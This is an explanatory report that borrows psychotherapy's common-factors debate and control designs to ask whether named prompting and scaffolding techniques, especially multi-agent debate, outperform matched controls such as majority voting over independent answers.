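# Do named prompting and scaffolding techniques work beyond what they have in common? Testing them with the methods of psychotherapy research

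## The question in psychotherapy and in prompting

A large language model is a program that takes in text, called the prompt, and continues it one token (a short word or a piece of a longer one) at a time. How well a model answers depends partly on the wording of the prompt and partly on the software around the model, and since about 2022 researchers have published a long series of methods for improving both. Many have names, such as chain-of-thought, self-consistency, ReAct and multi-agent debate, and each named method comes with an explanation of why it helps. The explanations differ more than the methods do, since nearly all the methods let the model write more, answer more than once, or start with more information about the task. A better score may therefore come from the feature a method's inventors had in mind, or from something the method shares with other methods.

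Since the 1930s, psychotherapy researchers have worked on a similar question, whether a given therapy helps through its own techniques or through what all therapies offer. *Are All Psychotherapies Created Equal?* (Lilienfeld and Arkowitz, Scientific American, 2012) repeats an estimate that at least 500 kinds of psychotherapy exist. Hundreds of randomised trials show that therapy helps people with depression, anxiety and other disorders, but the question of how a given therapy helps remains unsettled. Attempts to settle it have produced experimental designs and a good record of how such experiments go wrong, and both apply to prompting with little change.

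### From Rosenzweig to Wampold

The idea of common factors goes back to Rosenzweig's four-page paper *Some Implicit Common Factors in Diverse Methods of Psychotherapy* (1936). Every form of therapy had cured some patients, and psychoanalysts, Christian Scientists and practitioners of "treatment by persuasion" each took their cures as proof of their own theory. But the theories contradict one another, so the cures cannot all be explained by the theories being true. Rosenzweig suspected that the factors at work in a therapy often differ from the ones its practitioners name, and that the factors at work may be much more alike across therapies than the named ones. In his example, a psychoanalysis succeeds because the patient unlearns some bad social habits while dealing with the analyst. The cure is then evidence for Pavlov's theory of conditioning and gives Freud's doctrines very little support,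 even though a Freudian carried out the treatment.

Rosenzweig suggested that the shared factors might include unspoken processes, such as catharsis (the release of pent-up feeling), and the personality of the good therapist, since no single school has all the good therapists. A consistent doctrine might also help, whatever its content, because it gives a disorganised patient a scheme to organise around. Finally, he argued that because the parts of a personality depend on one another, a change at any significant point will spread to the rest, so it matters little where the therapist begins.

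Rosenzweig opened the paper with a line from *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, where the Dodo ends a race by declaring that "Everybody has won, and all must have prizes." He assumed that therapies were equally successful only "for purposes of exposition", and in the next sentence he called the assumption "not well-founded", since some treatments very likely suit some cases better than others. Later writers have often mistaken the line for a finding. Lilienfeld and Arkowitz write that he concluded from the literature that one therapy works about as well as another, and *The Role of Common Factors in Psychotherapy Outcomes* (Cuijpers, Reijnders and Huibers, 2019) credits him with observing comparable outcomes. *The Dodo Bird, The Archbishop, and The Squirrel* (Sanders, 2026), a doctoral thesis from the University of Ottawa, dates the "Dodo bird verdict", the claim that all psychotherapies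 are about equally effective, to 1975, when Lester Luborsky and colleagues borrowed the line to sum up a review of outcome studies. The step from equal outcomes to a common cause therefore began as a conditional: Rosenzweig asked what the therapies might share if they did equally well.

The psychiatrist Jerome Frank gave the most influential early answer in his book *Persuasion and Healing* (1961). He described four elements that every therapy contains: a working relationship between patient and therapist, a healing setting, a rationale that makes the treatment credible, and a structured procedure or ritual. The American Mental Health Foundation's essay *Psychotherapies, Part 1* lists the same four. It also calls the rationale a "myth", because therapists take successes as proof of it and explain failures away, so no result can refute it. The essay includes a remark by M. B. Parloff that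 every new therapy has been introduced with a claim to unique advantages and that none has ever been abandoned for failing to deliver them.

If different therapies share a remedy, their patients should share a complaint that it treats. The essay proposes demoralisation, a state of helplessness, isolation and lost self-esteem that brings people to therapy along with their particular symptoms. On this hypothesis, much of the improvement in any therapy is restored morale, and the symptoms ease as morale returns. The essay allows for exceptions, such as behaviour therapies, which seem to do somewhat better than less focused ones against phobias and compulsions.

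Bruce Wampold's contextual model is the most developed modern version. As Cuijpers and colleagues describe it, patient and therapist first form a basic bond, and therapy can then help through three pathways. The first is the real relationship with a caring and empathic person. The second is the hope a patient gains from an explanation of the trouble and a plan for dealing with it. The third is the specific ingredients of the therapy, which strengthen that hope and also get the patient to do healthy things, such as mending friendships or thinking in more helpful ways. In the rival "medical model", a specific ingredient repairs an identifiable deficit, as a drug might.

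So Wampold thinks therapists need some procedure, because it gives the patient a reason for hope and something to practise. But he denies that any one credible procedure is special. An experiment can easily miss this distinction. The contextual model predicts that removing every technique would make a therapy worse, but that exchanging one technique for another would make no difference.

### What the comparisons of therapies show

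*The specificity of psychotherapeutic competence*, a recent protocol for a study of therapists' interpersonal skills, summarises the case for common factors. Proponents argue that therapy has a large effect on average, that the differences between kinds of therapy are small and insignificant, and that shared features such as empathy and the quality of the alliance between patient and therapist predict success in every kind. Researchers can test the claim about small differences directly by assigning patients at random to different therapies and comparing how much each group improves. A meta-analysis then pools many such trials into a weighted average. The usual measure is the effect size *d*, the difference between two group means divided by the standard deviation. Even a small *d* can matter in practice. Sanders calculates that a *d* of 0.20 between two therapies would mean one additional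 better outcome for about every nine patients who received the better one.

If common factors account for nearly all of the benefit of therapy, the average difference between therapies should be close to zero. Cuijpers and colleagues add a second prediction, that results should vary between trials no more than expected by chance. Meta-analysts measure the excess variation with a percentage called *I*², where 25% counts as low and 75% as high. The review's table covers meta-analyses published from 2010 onwards that pooled at least ten comparisons. Its results are mixed, and four of them follow. CBT is cognitive behavioural therapy, which works on unhelpful thoughts and habits. EMDR is eye movement desensitisation and reprocessing, a treatment for trauma. A positive difference favours the therapy named first.

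| Comparison | Disorder | Comparisons pooled | Difference (95% interval) | *I*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBT against supportive therapy | Depression | 16 | 0.10 (−0.06 to 0.25) | 27% |
| Non-directive supportive therapy against other therapies | Depression | 30 | −0.20 (−0.32 to −0.08) | 30% |
| CBT against EMDR | Post-traumatic stress disorder | 11 | −0.43 (−0.86 to −0.01) | 75% |
| CBT against other therapies | Eating disorders | 11 | 0.31 (0.16 to 0.46) | 0% |

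The two rows on depression give similar results. Supportive therapy comes out slightly behind in both, and the intervals overlap heavily, but only the row with thirty comparisons has an interval narrow enough to exclude zero. The result for EMDR is harder to reconcile with the Dodo verdict, because neither treatment can be dismissed as a sham. Still, its interval only just excludes zero, and the trials' results vary a good deal. For eating disorders, CBT has a fairly clear advantage. There are too few trials to test the prediction about scatter, since the interval around the 27% in the first row runs from 0% to 59%.

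Defenders of the verdict reply that such differences come from weak comparison treatments and from researchers' allegiance to the winning therapy. Sanders addressed part of that objection by including only randomised, head-to-head trials of therapies that were each meant to work, in patients with diagnosed disorders. The average difference between two therapies, regardless of which won, was 0.27 (in Hedges' *g*, which is *d* with a correction for small samples). This figure is better read as an upper limit, because even two identical treatments will differ a little in any finite trial, and averaging absolute differences counts every such difference as positive.

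Comparing schools of therapy is more informative. Sanders found an average difference of 0.24 between therapies of the same school, such as two versions of CBT, and a difference of 0.15 between CBT and other schools. Sanders did not consider the gap between those figures meaningful, and warned that most of the trials had a high risk of bias. Therapies may well differ in how much they help, but a therapy's school is a poor guide to which ones help more.

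Cuijpers and colleagues conclude that no factor, common or specific, has yet been proven to be a mechanism of change in psychotherapy. They require that the factor change before the patient improves, that more of it produce more improvement, that no third variable explain both, that experiments manipulating it support its role, and that a sound theory connect the steps. Most of the research is correlational, and after fifty years of it they compare the field to a study stuck in its pilot phase.

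### Why equal outcomes leave the mechanism open

Suppose the Dodo verdict were right and every therapy worked equally well. Cuijpers and colleagues point out that different mechanisms could produce this result, as could a shared one. Depression affects a person's thinking, behaviour and relationships together. A therapy that changes the thinking may improve the relationships as a consequence, and a therapy that starts with the relationships may improve the thinking. Rosenzweig's argument about the interdependence of personality leads to the same conclusion. If a change in one part of the personality spreads to all the others, two therapies can produce the same result without sharing any technique, so the argument fits a little oddly in a list of common factors.

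Averages can also hide differences between patients. If one therapy helps sixty people in a hundred and another helps a different sixty, a trial will show a tie, although the choice of therapy would matter a great deal to individual patients. Measuring late can hide differences too. According to the American Mental Health Foundation essay, differences at the end of treatment usually disappear later, mostly because the patients in the less successful therapy catch up. Therapy may often speed up a recovery that would have happened anyway, in which case the therapies will look equal if the measurement is late enough, whatever they did.

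An unequal outcome is just as hard to interpret. Watkins and Newbold (2020), in *Factorial Designs Help to Understand How Psychological Therapy Works*, observe that a trial comparing two whole treatments tests all their components together. If one treatment does better, the trial can't show which component made the difference, and if neither does, some component may still have worked. They also distinguish a component from the mechanism through which it works. For example, behavioural activation, in which depressed patients schedule worthwhile activities, could be the active part of CBT and still work by changing what the patients think.

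People who say "this technique works" may therefore be making a weak claim or a much stronger one. For chain-of-thought prompting, the weakest claim is that scores go up when people use it. A stronger claim is that the written reasoning steps, rather than something else in the prompt, raise the scores. The strongest is that the steps help in the way the theory says, because the model uses each one to reach the next. Many techniques have plenty of evidence for the weakest claim, but that evidence does little to establish the other two.

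### Prompts, scaffolds and named techniques

Language models now seldom work from a bare prompt. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent systems, defines an agent as a pair ⟨M, H⟩. The model M interprets, reasons and proposes actions. The harness H governs what the model receives, which actions it may take, what the system stores between steps, and how it checks results and recovers from errors. This report follows others in calling the harness a scaffold, meaning the program around a language model that gives it prompts, tools, memory, retries or other model calls. A named technique is a prompting method or scaffold design published under its own name with a claim that it improves results. Its specific ingredient is the part that, according to its theory, produces the benefit. A common factor is anything the technique shares with its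 rivals that could explain the benefit instead.

Chain-of-thought prompting asks the model to write intermediate steps before the final answer, either by instruction or by showing worked examples. Its claimed ingredient is the reasoning, which is supposed to break a hard problem into easier ones and let the model build on what it has already written. Persona prompts change only the opening of the input, telling the model that it is, say, an experienced chemist or a sceptical reviewer, on the theory that the role brings out relevant knowledge or a more suitable way of working.

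Self-consistency samples several independent answers to one question, usually each with its own chain of thought, and takes the most frequent answer. The theory is that correct reasoning tends to reach the same answer, while mistaken reasoning tends to reach different ones. Multi-agent debate also starts with several answers, each from a separate instance of a model, but the instances then read each other's answers, revise their own and usually vote. Its specific ingredient is the exchange, in which one instance's argument exposes another's error.

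In self-correction, the model criticises and then rewrites its own answer, sometimes over several rounds. The claim is that a model can detect mistakes on review that it made in the first draft. ReAct, short for "reasoning and acting", alternates written reasoning with actions such as a web search, and adds the result of each action to the prompt for the next step. Its claimed ingredient is this alternation, in which the reasoning guides the next action and the results keep the reasoning based on facts.

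Map-reduce delegation takes its name from a pattern in distributed computing. A program divides a task into parts, sends each part to a separate model call (a "worker"), and has a final call (the "reducer") combine the results. The division is meant to help by giving each worker a smaller, more manageable problem.

### Candidate common factors

Guo and colleagues write that prompting techniques can clarify the task, constrain the output format and draw out abilities that the model already has. Only the last of these resembles what most inventors claim for their methods. Almost any careful prompt could make the task clearer and the format tidier, so both effects belong in the fuller list below of possible explanations for a technique's gain. Experiments would have to show whether any of them accounts for the gain from a particular technique.

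| Candidate factor | How it could raise a score by itself | Techniques that bring it along |
|---|---|---|
| Extra samples | More attempts give more chances of a right answer, and a vote discards scattered errors | Self-consistency, debate |
| More tokens | A longer output gives the model more computation before it commits to an answer | Chain-of-thought, self-correction, debate, ReAct |
| Added task information | Examples and hints show what kind of answer the task requires | Chain-of-thought with worked examples; personas that name a field or an audience |
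| Answer format | The scorer can read the answer more reliably, or the new format makes the question easier | Any technique that prescribes a layout or rewrites the question, including map-reduce |
| Tools | A search engine or calculator supplies what the model lacks | ReAct and most agent scaffolds |
| Retries | A failed attempt leads to another, sometimes with an error message attached | Self-correction, agent scaffolds |
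| Tuning effort | The developers polish the prompts of the new method and leave the baseline as it was | Any named technique |

Some rows have close parallels in therapy trials. Watkins and Newbold note that placebo therapies tend to differ from real ones in the number and length of sessions and in the therapists' training. These roughly correspond to tokens and tuning effort in prompting.

Whether a factor is common or specific depends on the claim being tested. Self-consistency consists entirely of repeated sampling and a vote, so these are its specific ingredients. Debate is supposed to work through the exchange of arguments, so in a test of debate, sampling and voting are common factors that have to be ruled out. A common factor can still produce a real benefit. If extra samples explain all of debate's improvement, users could get the same improvement from plain sampling and skip the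 debate. Watkins and Newbold similarly argue that if common factors accounted for most of therapy's effect, therapists should train mainly in building relationships and giving a convincing rationale.

The row on answer format needs separate treatment because a format can change a score without making any answer better, and a scaffold can change the format without its users noticing. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, found that this happened in a map-reduce scaffold for multiple-choice questions. The step that divided each question dropped the answer options. In a check of 150 inputs to that step, 75 contained option markers, but no more than five inputs still had them at any worker position. The workers therefore answered open-ended questions, and the reducer, which received the options, had to turn those answers into a choice. A reader who knew only that "map-reduce" had changed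 the score would naturally have attributed the change to the division of labour rather than to the format.

Gringras then varied format and scaffold separately, using a different scaffold that gave the whole question to three workers and combined their answers. On 1,100 multiple-choice trials, the models gave 772 good answers both with and without the scaffold. In open-ended form, they gave 843 without it and 837 with it. Adding the scaffold therefore changed the total by at most six answers, while changing the format changed it by at least 65. Some of the format difference may come from the scoring, since a program extracted the multiple-choice answers and another language model judged the open-ended ones. Scores were higher with open-ended questions on a test of social bias and one of sycophancy (agreeing with the user at the expense of the truth), but lower on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.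 Before crediting a technique, an experimenter has to rule out the effect of format on the specific test used, because format may have the opposite effect on another test.

The table omits the model's own ability because it belongs to no technique. Its counterpart in therapy is what the patient brings: the severity of the illness, personal strengths, and the events and people in the patient's life outside therapy. Researchers have tried to estimate what percentage of improvement comes from these factors, but their evidence is weak. Keeping ability separate guards against comparing a new scaffold on a new model with an old scaffold on an old model and attributing the whole difference to the scaffold.

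### How far the comparison carries

Psychotherapy research and prompting research both compare packages of many parts. Gringras says that each scaffold in the study brings its own internal prompts, so an estimated effect belongs to the whole package as built. Watkins and Newbold make the same point about therapies. Both fields also reward people for showing that their method is different. The American Mental Health Foundation essay remarks that therapists' prestige and income depend on showing that their method beats the others, which leads them to credit their successes to whatever sets it apart. A researcher who publishes a named prompting technique is under similar pressure.

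A model, though, is far easier to experiment on than a patient. An experimenter can give a model a question, clear the context, and give it the same question again under another technique, whereas a patient who has been through one therapy has been changed by it before starting the next. Experiments on models can also be much larger. In one meta-analysis of 46 trials that compared CBT for depression with another therapy, the average trial had 52 patients; Gringras scored 60,112 responses in the main experiment, although they came from only six models and so are much better evidence about those six than about models in general. An experimenter can also delete one sentence from a prompt and change nothing else, while no therapist can repeat a session exactly with one element removed. And many tasks for models have answers that a program can check, whereas Cuijpers and colleagues note that psychotherapy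 has no objective tests of its outcomes, only patients' reports and clinical interviews.

Findings about prompting, however, go out of date faster than findings about psychotherapy. A trial of CBT from the 1980s still bears on patients today because people with depression have not changed much since, whereas developers replace their models within months. Gringras's paper is dated October 2026 and reports on models as their makers served them in February. A technique that helped those models may do nothing for their successors, partly because developers copy what works. Guo and colleagues describe how planning, tool use, checking and recovery from errors, which scaffolds used to handle, are increasingly part of a model's training. The "no technique" condition in an experiment is then a model that has already been trained to do some of what the technique does, much as if the control group in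 a therapy trial had spent a year in therapy beforehand. Tests also become too easy. The survey lists several well-known question sets on which leading models score close to the maximum, and two techniques that tie near the top of such a test may differ considerably on harder work.

The methods that came out of the common-factors debate work for prompts without the theories' psychological content, such as Frank's demoralised patient and Wampold's pathway of hope, which concern people. If a prompt opens with an encouraging sentence and the answers improve, an experimenter can replace that sentence with a neutral one of the same length and measure how the score changes, without deciding whether a model can hope.

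## Choosing a fair comparison

Replacing an encouraging sentence in a prompt with a neutral one tests only the effect of that sentence. Testing whether the whole prompt works better than a different prompt, or better than a bare question, requires a separate control for each claim. Even a large difference from one control can't replace a test against another.

### Four claims and their controls

| Claim | Control it needs | Example: multi-agent debate |
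|---|---|---|
| The package beats nothing | The same model with a plain prompt | One answer to each question |
| The package beats a rival | Another method that is meant to work, run with equal care | Self-correction as its own advocates would run it |
| The package beats a matched control | The same common factors without the specific ingredient | A vote over as many independent answers as the debate generates |
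| The stated mechanism produces the benefit | A look-alike in place of the ingredient, and a measurement of the step the theory describes | Agents that read arguments about some other question |

A user who only wants better answers needs evidence for just the first or second claim. The third matters to anyone deciding whether to build the technique or use the simpler control instead. The fourth matters to anyone who wants to improve the technique or apply it to a new task, because they need to know which part to keep. Evidence for the third claim does not establish the fourth. For example, agents that read one another's answers might improve only because any extra text makes them look at the question again.

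### What therapy trials learned about controls

The cheapest control in psychotherapy research is the waiting list. Some volunteers start therapy at once, and the rest start a few months later. The comparison accounts for recovery that would have happened anyway, but people on the list get no attention, no explanation of their trouble and no plan, so the treatment's measured advantage includes the effects of everything that therapies share. The list may also slow recovery, because someone with an appointment in three months has a reason to put off other steps. *Waiting List May Be a Nocebo Condition in Psychotherapy Trials* (Furukawa, Noma et al., 2014) pooled trials of CBT for depression and found that patients on waiting lists did worse than patients who received no treatment.

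A plain prompt can hold a model back too. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) told their single-answer baseline to keep its reasoning to four lines. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, solved 25.6% of a set of hard arithmetic problems this way. With a prompt that allowed longer reasoning and included an instruction to check its work, it solved 43.5%, still with one answer per problem. Much of what a scaffold gains over the first prompt could come from lifting the four-line limit.

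A psychological placebo is a stricter control, in which the patient meets an attentive therapist who leaves out the techniques under test. *Establishing Specificity in Psychotherapy* (Baskin, Tierney and colleagues, 2003) sorted placebo-controlled trials by how closely the placebo matched the therapy in structure: the number and length of sessions, group or individual format, the therapists' training, and whether patients could talk about their own problems. The therapies had an advantage of about *d* = 0.47 over poorly matched placebos and about 0.15 over well-matched ones. The two sets of trials may have differed in other ways, so structure may not explain the whole difference. Researchers also disagree about what a well-matched placebo is. A trained therapist who listens to a patient's real problems for twelve sessions is close to giving supportive therapy, so some of the "placebo" benefit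 may be a treatment effect.

To compare a therapy fairly with another, researchers need the other to be bona fide, meaning that it has a psychological rationale and that trained therapists deliver it in earnest and adapt it to the patient. Counselling in which therapists must steer patients away from the event that troubles them would not qualify. In prompting, a comparison technique is bona fide if its advocates would choose the wording, sampling settings and output limits used to test it.

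### What a vote achieves by itself

Multi-agent debate has gone through all four kinds of test. Du, Li and colleagues introduced it in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023) and reported that debating copies of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did better than a single copy on arithmetic, factual questions and short biographies. Their debates used three agents and two rounds, so each debate generated six answers. Comparing a debate with a single answer therefore doesn't separate the effect of exchanging arguments from the effect of five extra attempts.

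Extra attempts can help a good deal. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly and gives nine independent answers. The majority is right if at least five of them are:

P = Σ C(9, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(9−k), for k = 5 to 9, ≈ 0.73

C(9, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the 9 answers are right. Accuracy rises from 60% to 73% even though no answer has influenced any other.

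Voting usually helps less with samples from a real model, because the model tends to repeat its mistakes on the same question. Suppose it has a 90% chance of being right on half of the questions and a 30% chance on the other half. Single answers are again right 60% of the time, but a vote among nine answers is right only about 55% of the time. Voting makes the model almost certain to be right on the easy half but wrong more often on the hard half. It can help more on questions with many possible answers, because the right answer can win with fewer than half of the votes if the wrong votes are split.

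Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, re-analysed the tables of nine studies of multi-agent systems. In one of them, by Choi and colleagues, single answers averaged 67.0% over 14 pairs of model and test, a debate among five agents averaged 71.5%, and a vote over five answers averaged 74.7%. The vote used the agents' own first-round answers, so the better score was available before the debate began. Across the nine studies, the multi-agent system beat a single answer in 123 comparisons that also included a vote, and in 53 of these it did not beat the vote. Most of those 53 leads over a single answer were within the noise. Six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, so these counts are a poor guide to the literature as a whole.

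### Debate against nine independent answers

Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, ran more than 5,500 debates and control runs on 23 models from eleven vendors. The models ranged in size from 0.6 to 109 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). In the standard debate, three copies of a model answered a question, revised their answers twice after reading the others', and voted. Each debate produced nine answers, so the control was a vote over nine independent answers from the same model.

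| Test | One agent | Debate | Vote over nine answers | Debate with personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2 | 91.5 | 90.6 | 90.0 |
| GSM8K (school maths problems) | 87.9 | 91.2 | 91.0 | 88.5 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 69.9 | 76.5 | 76.8 | 75.2 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 72.6 | 78.3 | 80.6 | 73.9 |
| Biographies (checkable claims that are true) | 54.6 | 55.6 | 64.6 | 51.8 |

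The figures are average percentages over the 23 models. Debate beat one agent by 3.3 to 6.6 percentage points on GSM8K, MMLU and CommonsenseQA. Most models had no room to improve on arithmetic. Debate tied with nine votes on the first three tests and lost by 2.3 points on CommonsenseQA. Debate's large deficit on biographies comes partly from the scoring, which pooled claims from nine texts for the control but only three for debate.

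The agents did correct one another, and helpful changes of answer outnumbered harmful ones by about two to one. Nearly all of the improvement came with the first exchange. In ten teams that mixed different models, accuracy rose from 84.6% for a vote over the first answers to 87.2% after one exchange. The exchange still didn't beat a vote that used the same number of generations for fresh answers, which fixed at least as many errors.

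Debate first looked worse than this because of a fault in the experiment. A debate's transcript grows every round, and it grows quickly when models write long private reasoning before they answer. For five of the models, the transcript outgrew the context window, the most text the software lets a model handle at once. The agents then returned blank answers, which the scorer marked wrong. In seven-agent debates with Qwen3.5-27B, at least 93% of the final answers on three of the tests were blank. In one comparison over all the models, debate trailed the vote by 1.84 points before Ferreira and colleagues enlarged the window and by 0.06 points afterwards.

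A second fault had the opposite effect. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, debate scored 3.2 points higher than the vote. The software was supposed to allow reasoning models 40,960 tokens for thinking, but it identified them by name and missed eight, which got 4,096. Both arms had the same limit in each run, but the lower limit favoured debate because independent answers ran out of tokens mid-calculation, whereas debaters could use their peers' answers and finish early. With the limit corrected, debate scored 0.6 points lower than the vote.

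### Personas and mixed teams

One defence of debate is that it needs more varied participants, because identical copies of a model may add little to one another's answers. Ferreira and colleagues tested this with a set of 50 personas. They turned each persona's description into a list of numbers inside the model under test, arranged the similarities between a team's members in a matrix, and used its determinant as the team's diversity score. The score is near zero for near-duplicates and grows as the personas differ. For every model, they assembled eleven three-agent teams, ranging from the most redundant to the most diverse.

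Teams of near-duplicate personas did worst, scoring lower than debate without personas by 4.3 points on GSM8K, 4.2 on MMLU and 7.3 on CommonsenseQA. Making the personas more diverse recovered at most part of that loss. If diversity made debate work, the near-duplicates should have matched the team with no personas, and accuracy should have risen from there as diversity increased. The loss therefore came from having personas at all, and differences in the length of their descriptions explained little of it.

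The personas were deliberately strange, including a pirate captain and a Zen master who speaks in koans. The personas hurt the most capable models least, and on two of the tests the largest model did better with diverse persona teams than with a vote. An "experienced chemist" prompt could easily have a different effect in a large model.

Mixing models gave a more useful result, but voting did better than debate. Eighty teams of three different models averaged 88.4% when they debated, while a vote over nine independent answers from the same three models averaged 89.4%. The difference was 1.04 points (95% interval 0.52 to 1.61) and was almost the same on a second set of questions. Some teams of weaker models beat their best member by ten points or more, and this happened more often with voting than with debate. Diversity helped these teams because their members made different mistakes, and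 voting was enough to take advantage of that. Debate beat voting by 0.44 points in teams made up entirely of strong models.

### Replacing the arguments

To test the mechanism, Bertalanič and Fortuna kept the rounds of revision the same and varied what the agents read. They ran teams of ten copies of a model for three rounds under three conditions. In the debate, each agent received the answers and reasoning of the other nine. In the self-correction control, it received the same revision prompt with only its own previous answer. In the third condition, it received reasoning about unrelated problems, which lengthened the prompt without adding any argument about the question. All the teams voted at the end.

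| Test | Model | One answer | Debate | Unrelated reasoning | Self-correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard (arithmetic) | Qwen2.5-7B | 25.6 | 58.8 | 63.2 | 61.0 |
| | Ministral-3-8B | 24.7 | 20.7 | 31.3 | 48.3 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 19.7 | 39.3 | 40.3 | 41.0 |
| MMLU-Hard (science, logic, accounting) | Qwen2.5-7B | 57.3 | 60.7 | 65.0 | 66.7 |
| | Ministral-3-8B | 53.7 | 62.0 | 65.3 | 65.3 |
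| | Llama-3.1-8B | 46.0 | 45.0 | 43.7 | 47.7 |

The first row shows how much the result depends on the control. Debate scored more than twice as high as a single answer, but the same team did slightly better when its members never saw one another's work, and better still when they read about the wrong problems. Debate scored lower than the stronger of these two controls in all six rows. The differences were statistically significant for Qwen and Ministral but not for Llama.

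The unrelated texts were coherent worked solutions, so they may have reminded the agents of useful arithmetic or the required answer format. Like a therapist who listens well, they were not an inert placebo. Even so, they make it hard to attribute the improvement in the first row to the peers' arguments about the actual problem.

The study covers only three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, one team size and one revision prompt, and every row except the first is based on 100 questions that each team answered three times. Its initial limit of 350 tokens per answer was also too low. Ministral's debate score on MMLU-Hard was 26.3 points below its self-correction score, mainly because 82.2% of its final debate answers were cut off before stating a choice. When Bertalanič and Fortuna raised the limit to 1,024 tokens, the gap fell to 3.3 points.

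Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives a simple model of how an exchange can hurt. Let *p* be the share of agents with the right answer, *a* the chance that a wrong agent becomes right in the next round, and *b* the chance that a right agent becomes wrong. Then *p* changes by (1 − *p*)*a* − *pb*, which is negative whenever *p* is above *a*/(*a* + *b*). In Bertalanič and Fortuna's debates on GSM-Hard, Ministral had *a* = 10.7% and *b* = 70.0%, so debate should pull down any team with more than about 13% of its agents right, and the team's score did fall from 27.7% to 20.7%. For Qwen the turning point was about 73%, and debate raised its score. Self-correction raised it further. A debate can thus repair more errors than it introduces and still lose to its control. (The model assumes that the chances stay the same however many peers are right, which is unlikely to hold exactly.)

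Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also ran a placebo test, with five copies of Llama 3.1 8B debating 250 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Debate scored 56.7%, compared with 55.0% when each message came from a debate about a different question. With 250 questions, that difference is too small to mean much.

A claim about how a technique works also predicts what happens between using it and scoring the result. For debate, it predicts that agents will change their minds when they meet a good argument. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) compared agents' first and last positions on 50 political and social opinion questions and found the same choice in 92.2% to 96.6% of cases, even though instructions to be friendly or hostile strongly changed how much agreement the agents expressed. These questions have no right answer, so an agent that kept its view made no mistake.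 The finding is better used as a warning against treating a lively transcript as proof that the exchange had any effect.

### What "budget-matched" should mean

Ferreira and colleagues compared debates with nine independent answers, using the same number of generations for each. The debates also wrote about as many tokens as the independent answers, with a ratio of 1.06. But they used 3.4 times as many tokens in total and took 1.6 times as long, because agents have to read the growing transcript in every round.

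A formula from Sajjadi Mohammadabadi shows where the extra tokens come from. Let *K* agents debate for *T* rounds and read all earlier answers each time, and let *r* be the answer's share of the tokens in one ordinary sample. The debate then costs as much as

*KT* + ½*K*²*T*(*T* − 1)*r*

independent samples. For three agents and three rounds this is 9 + 27*r*. If answers make up 80% of a sample's tokens, the result is about 31 samples, or 3.4 times nine. A control matched on total tokens would therefore vote over about 31 answers.

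A comparison can't be exactly equal in every unit, and it doesn't need to be. Under Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's rule, how much the control must use depends on the claim. To show that a technique adds something, it has to beat a control that used at least as much of the chosen resource. To show that it does not beat the best simple method, it is enough that it fails to beat a control that used no more. Ferreira and colleagues' main result meets this second standard, since debate only tied with a vote that used less than a third of the tokens. Some of their five-agent teams beat a vote over fifteen answers by 2.8 points on MMLU, but the vote again used fewer tokens, so the gain can't be attributed to the exchange between agents. *Bias Control and Injection for Multi-Agent Aggregation* (2026) shows how to follow the rule in practice by giving each baseline the nearest tested token budget at or above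 that of the new method.

Methods given the same token limit may still use very different numbers of tokens. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi, 2026) allowed single answers, three-sample votes and debates to generate up to 960 tokens per question. On MuSiQue, a test whose questions require several facts in a chain, a vote typically used 26 to 117 tokens and a debate 422 to 518. Debate scored highest in one of the four pairs of model and test, Llama on MuSiQue, where it reached 43.7% and the vote 40.3%. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the additional tokens could explain this lead.

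Which unit to match depends on the purpose of the comparison. A company that pays by the token should match money, counting input and output at their separate prices, while someone waiting for an answer will care about time. Generated tokens are a reasonable first choice for testing a claim about how a technique works, because they measure how much reasoning the model could write down. The experimenter should choose the unit before seeing any scores and record the other units as well.

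### Evidence in debate's favour

*Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues, 2026) found a benefit from debate at a comparable budget. The study ran Llama 3.1 70B on 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions with many settings of each method, and estimated computing time from formulas for arithmetic and memory transfer. A single answer scored 64.3%, the best vote 68.7% and the best debate 70.0%. Mixture-of-agents, in which several model calls propose answers and later layers of calls combine them, reached 71.4%. Voting had stopped improving at about ten samples, so a larger budget would probably not have closed the gap.

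Debate's lead over voting is 13 questions in 1,000, and each score has a margin of error of about three points either way. Wunderlich and colleagues also compared the methods at their best settings on the same questions used to choose those settings, which can favor whichever method has more settings to try. A model reads a prompt much faster than it writes, so debate's rereading takes up little of a time budget but counts in full against a token budget. Mixture-of-agents has a larger lead, which is harder to dismiss. However, in Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's test with an 8-billion-parameter model, it scored 7.2 points below a vote with equal tokens. A 70-billion-parameter model may be better at combining answers, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to show this.

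Other positive results come from redesigned debates. *WISE* (2025) reports that a system combining different models gained substantially more than repeated sampling on visual puzzles, at a similar budget. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, report that simple changes based on human deliberation can make debate much more effective. Both may be right without contradicting the null results for plain debate. But a redesigned system needs its own matched control, because its new weighting, roles and models could beat repeated sampling for reasons unrelated to the exchange. Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *Voting or Consensus?*, show how much the way a debate ends can matter. On a set of murder mysteries, debates that ended in a simple vote scored 55.2% and debates that ended when most agents agreed scored 27.8%, while a single chain of thought scored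 29.5%. Their main comparison doesn't include a vote over independent answers, so it can't show how much of the voting debates' advantage over a single chain of thought came from discussion.

Debate might also help on some questions even if it does nothing on average. Hu and colleagues found that for Llama on MuSiQue, when three samples gave three different answers, debate was right 35% of the time and voting 16%. On the other questions, voting was slightly more accurate. Using debate only when all three answers differed beat the best single method by 1.3 points with Llama and 1.7 with Ministral, but both intervals included zero.

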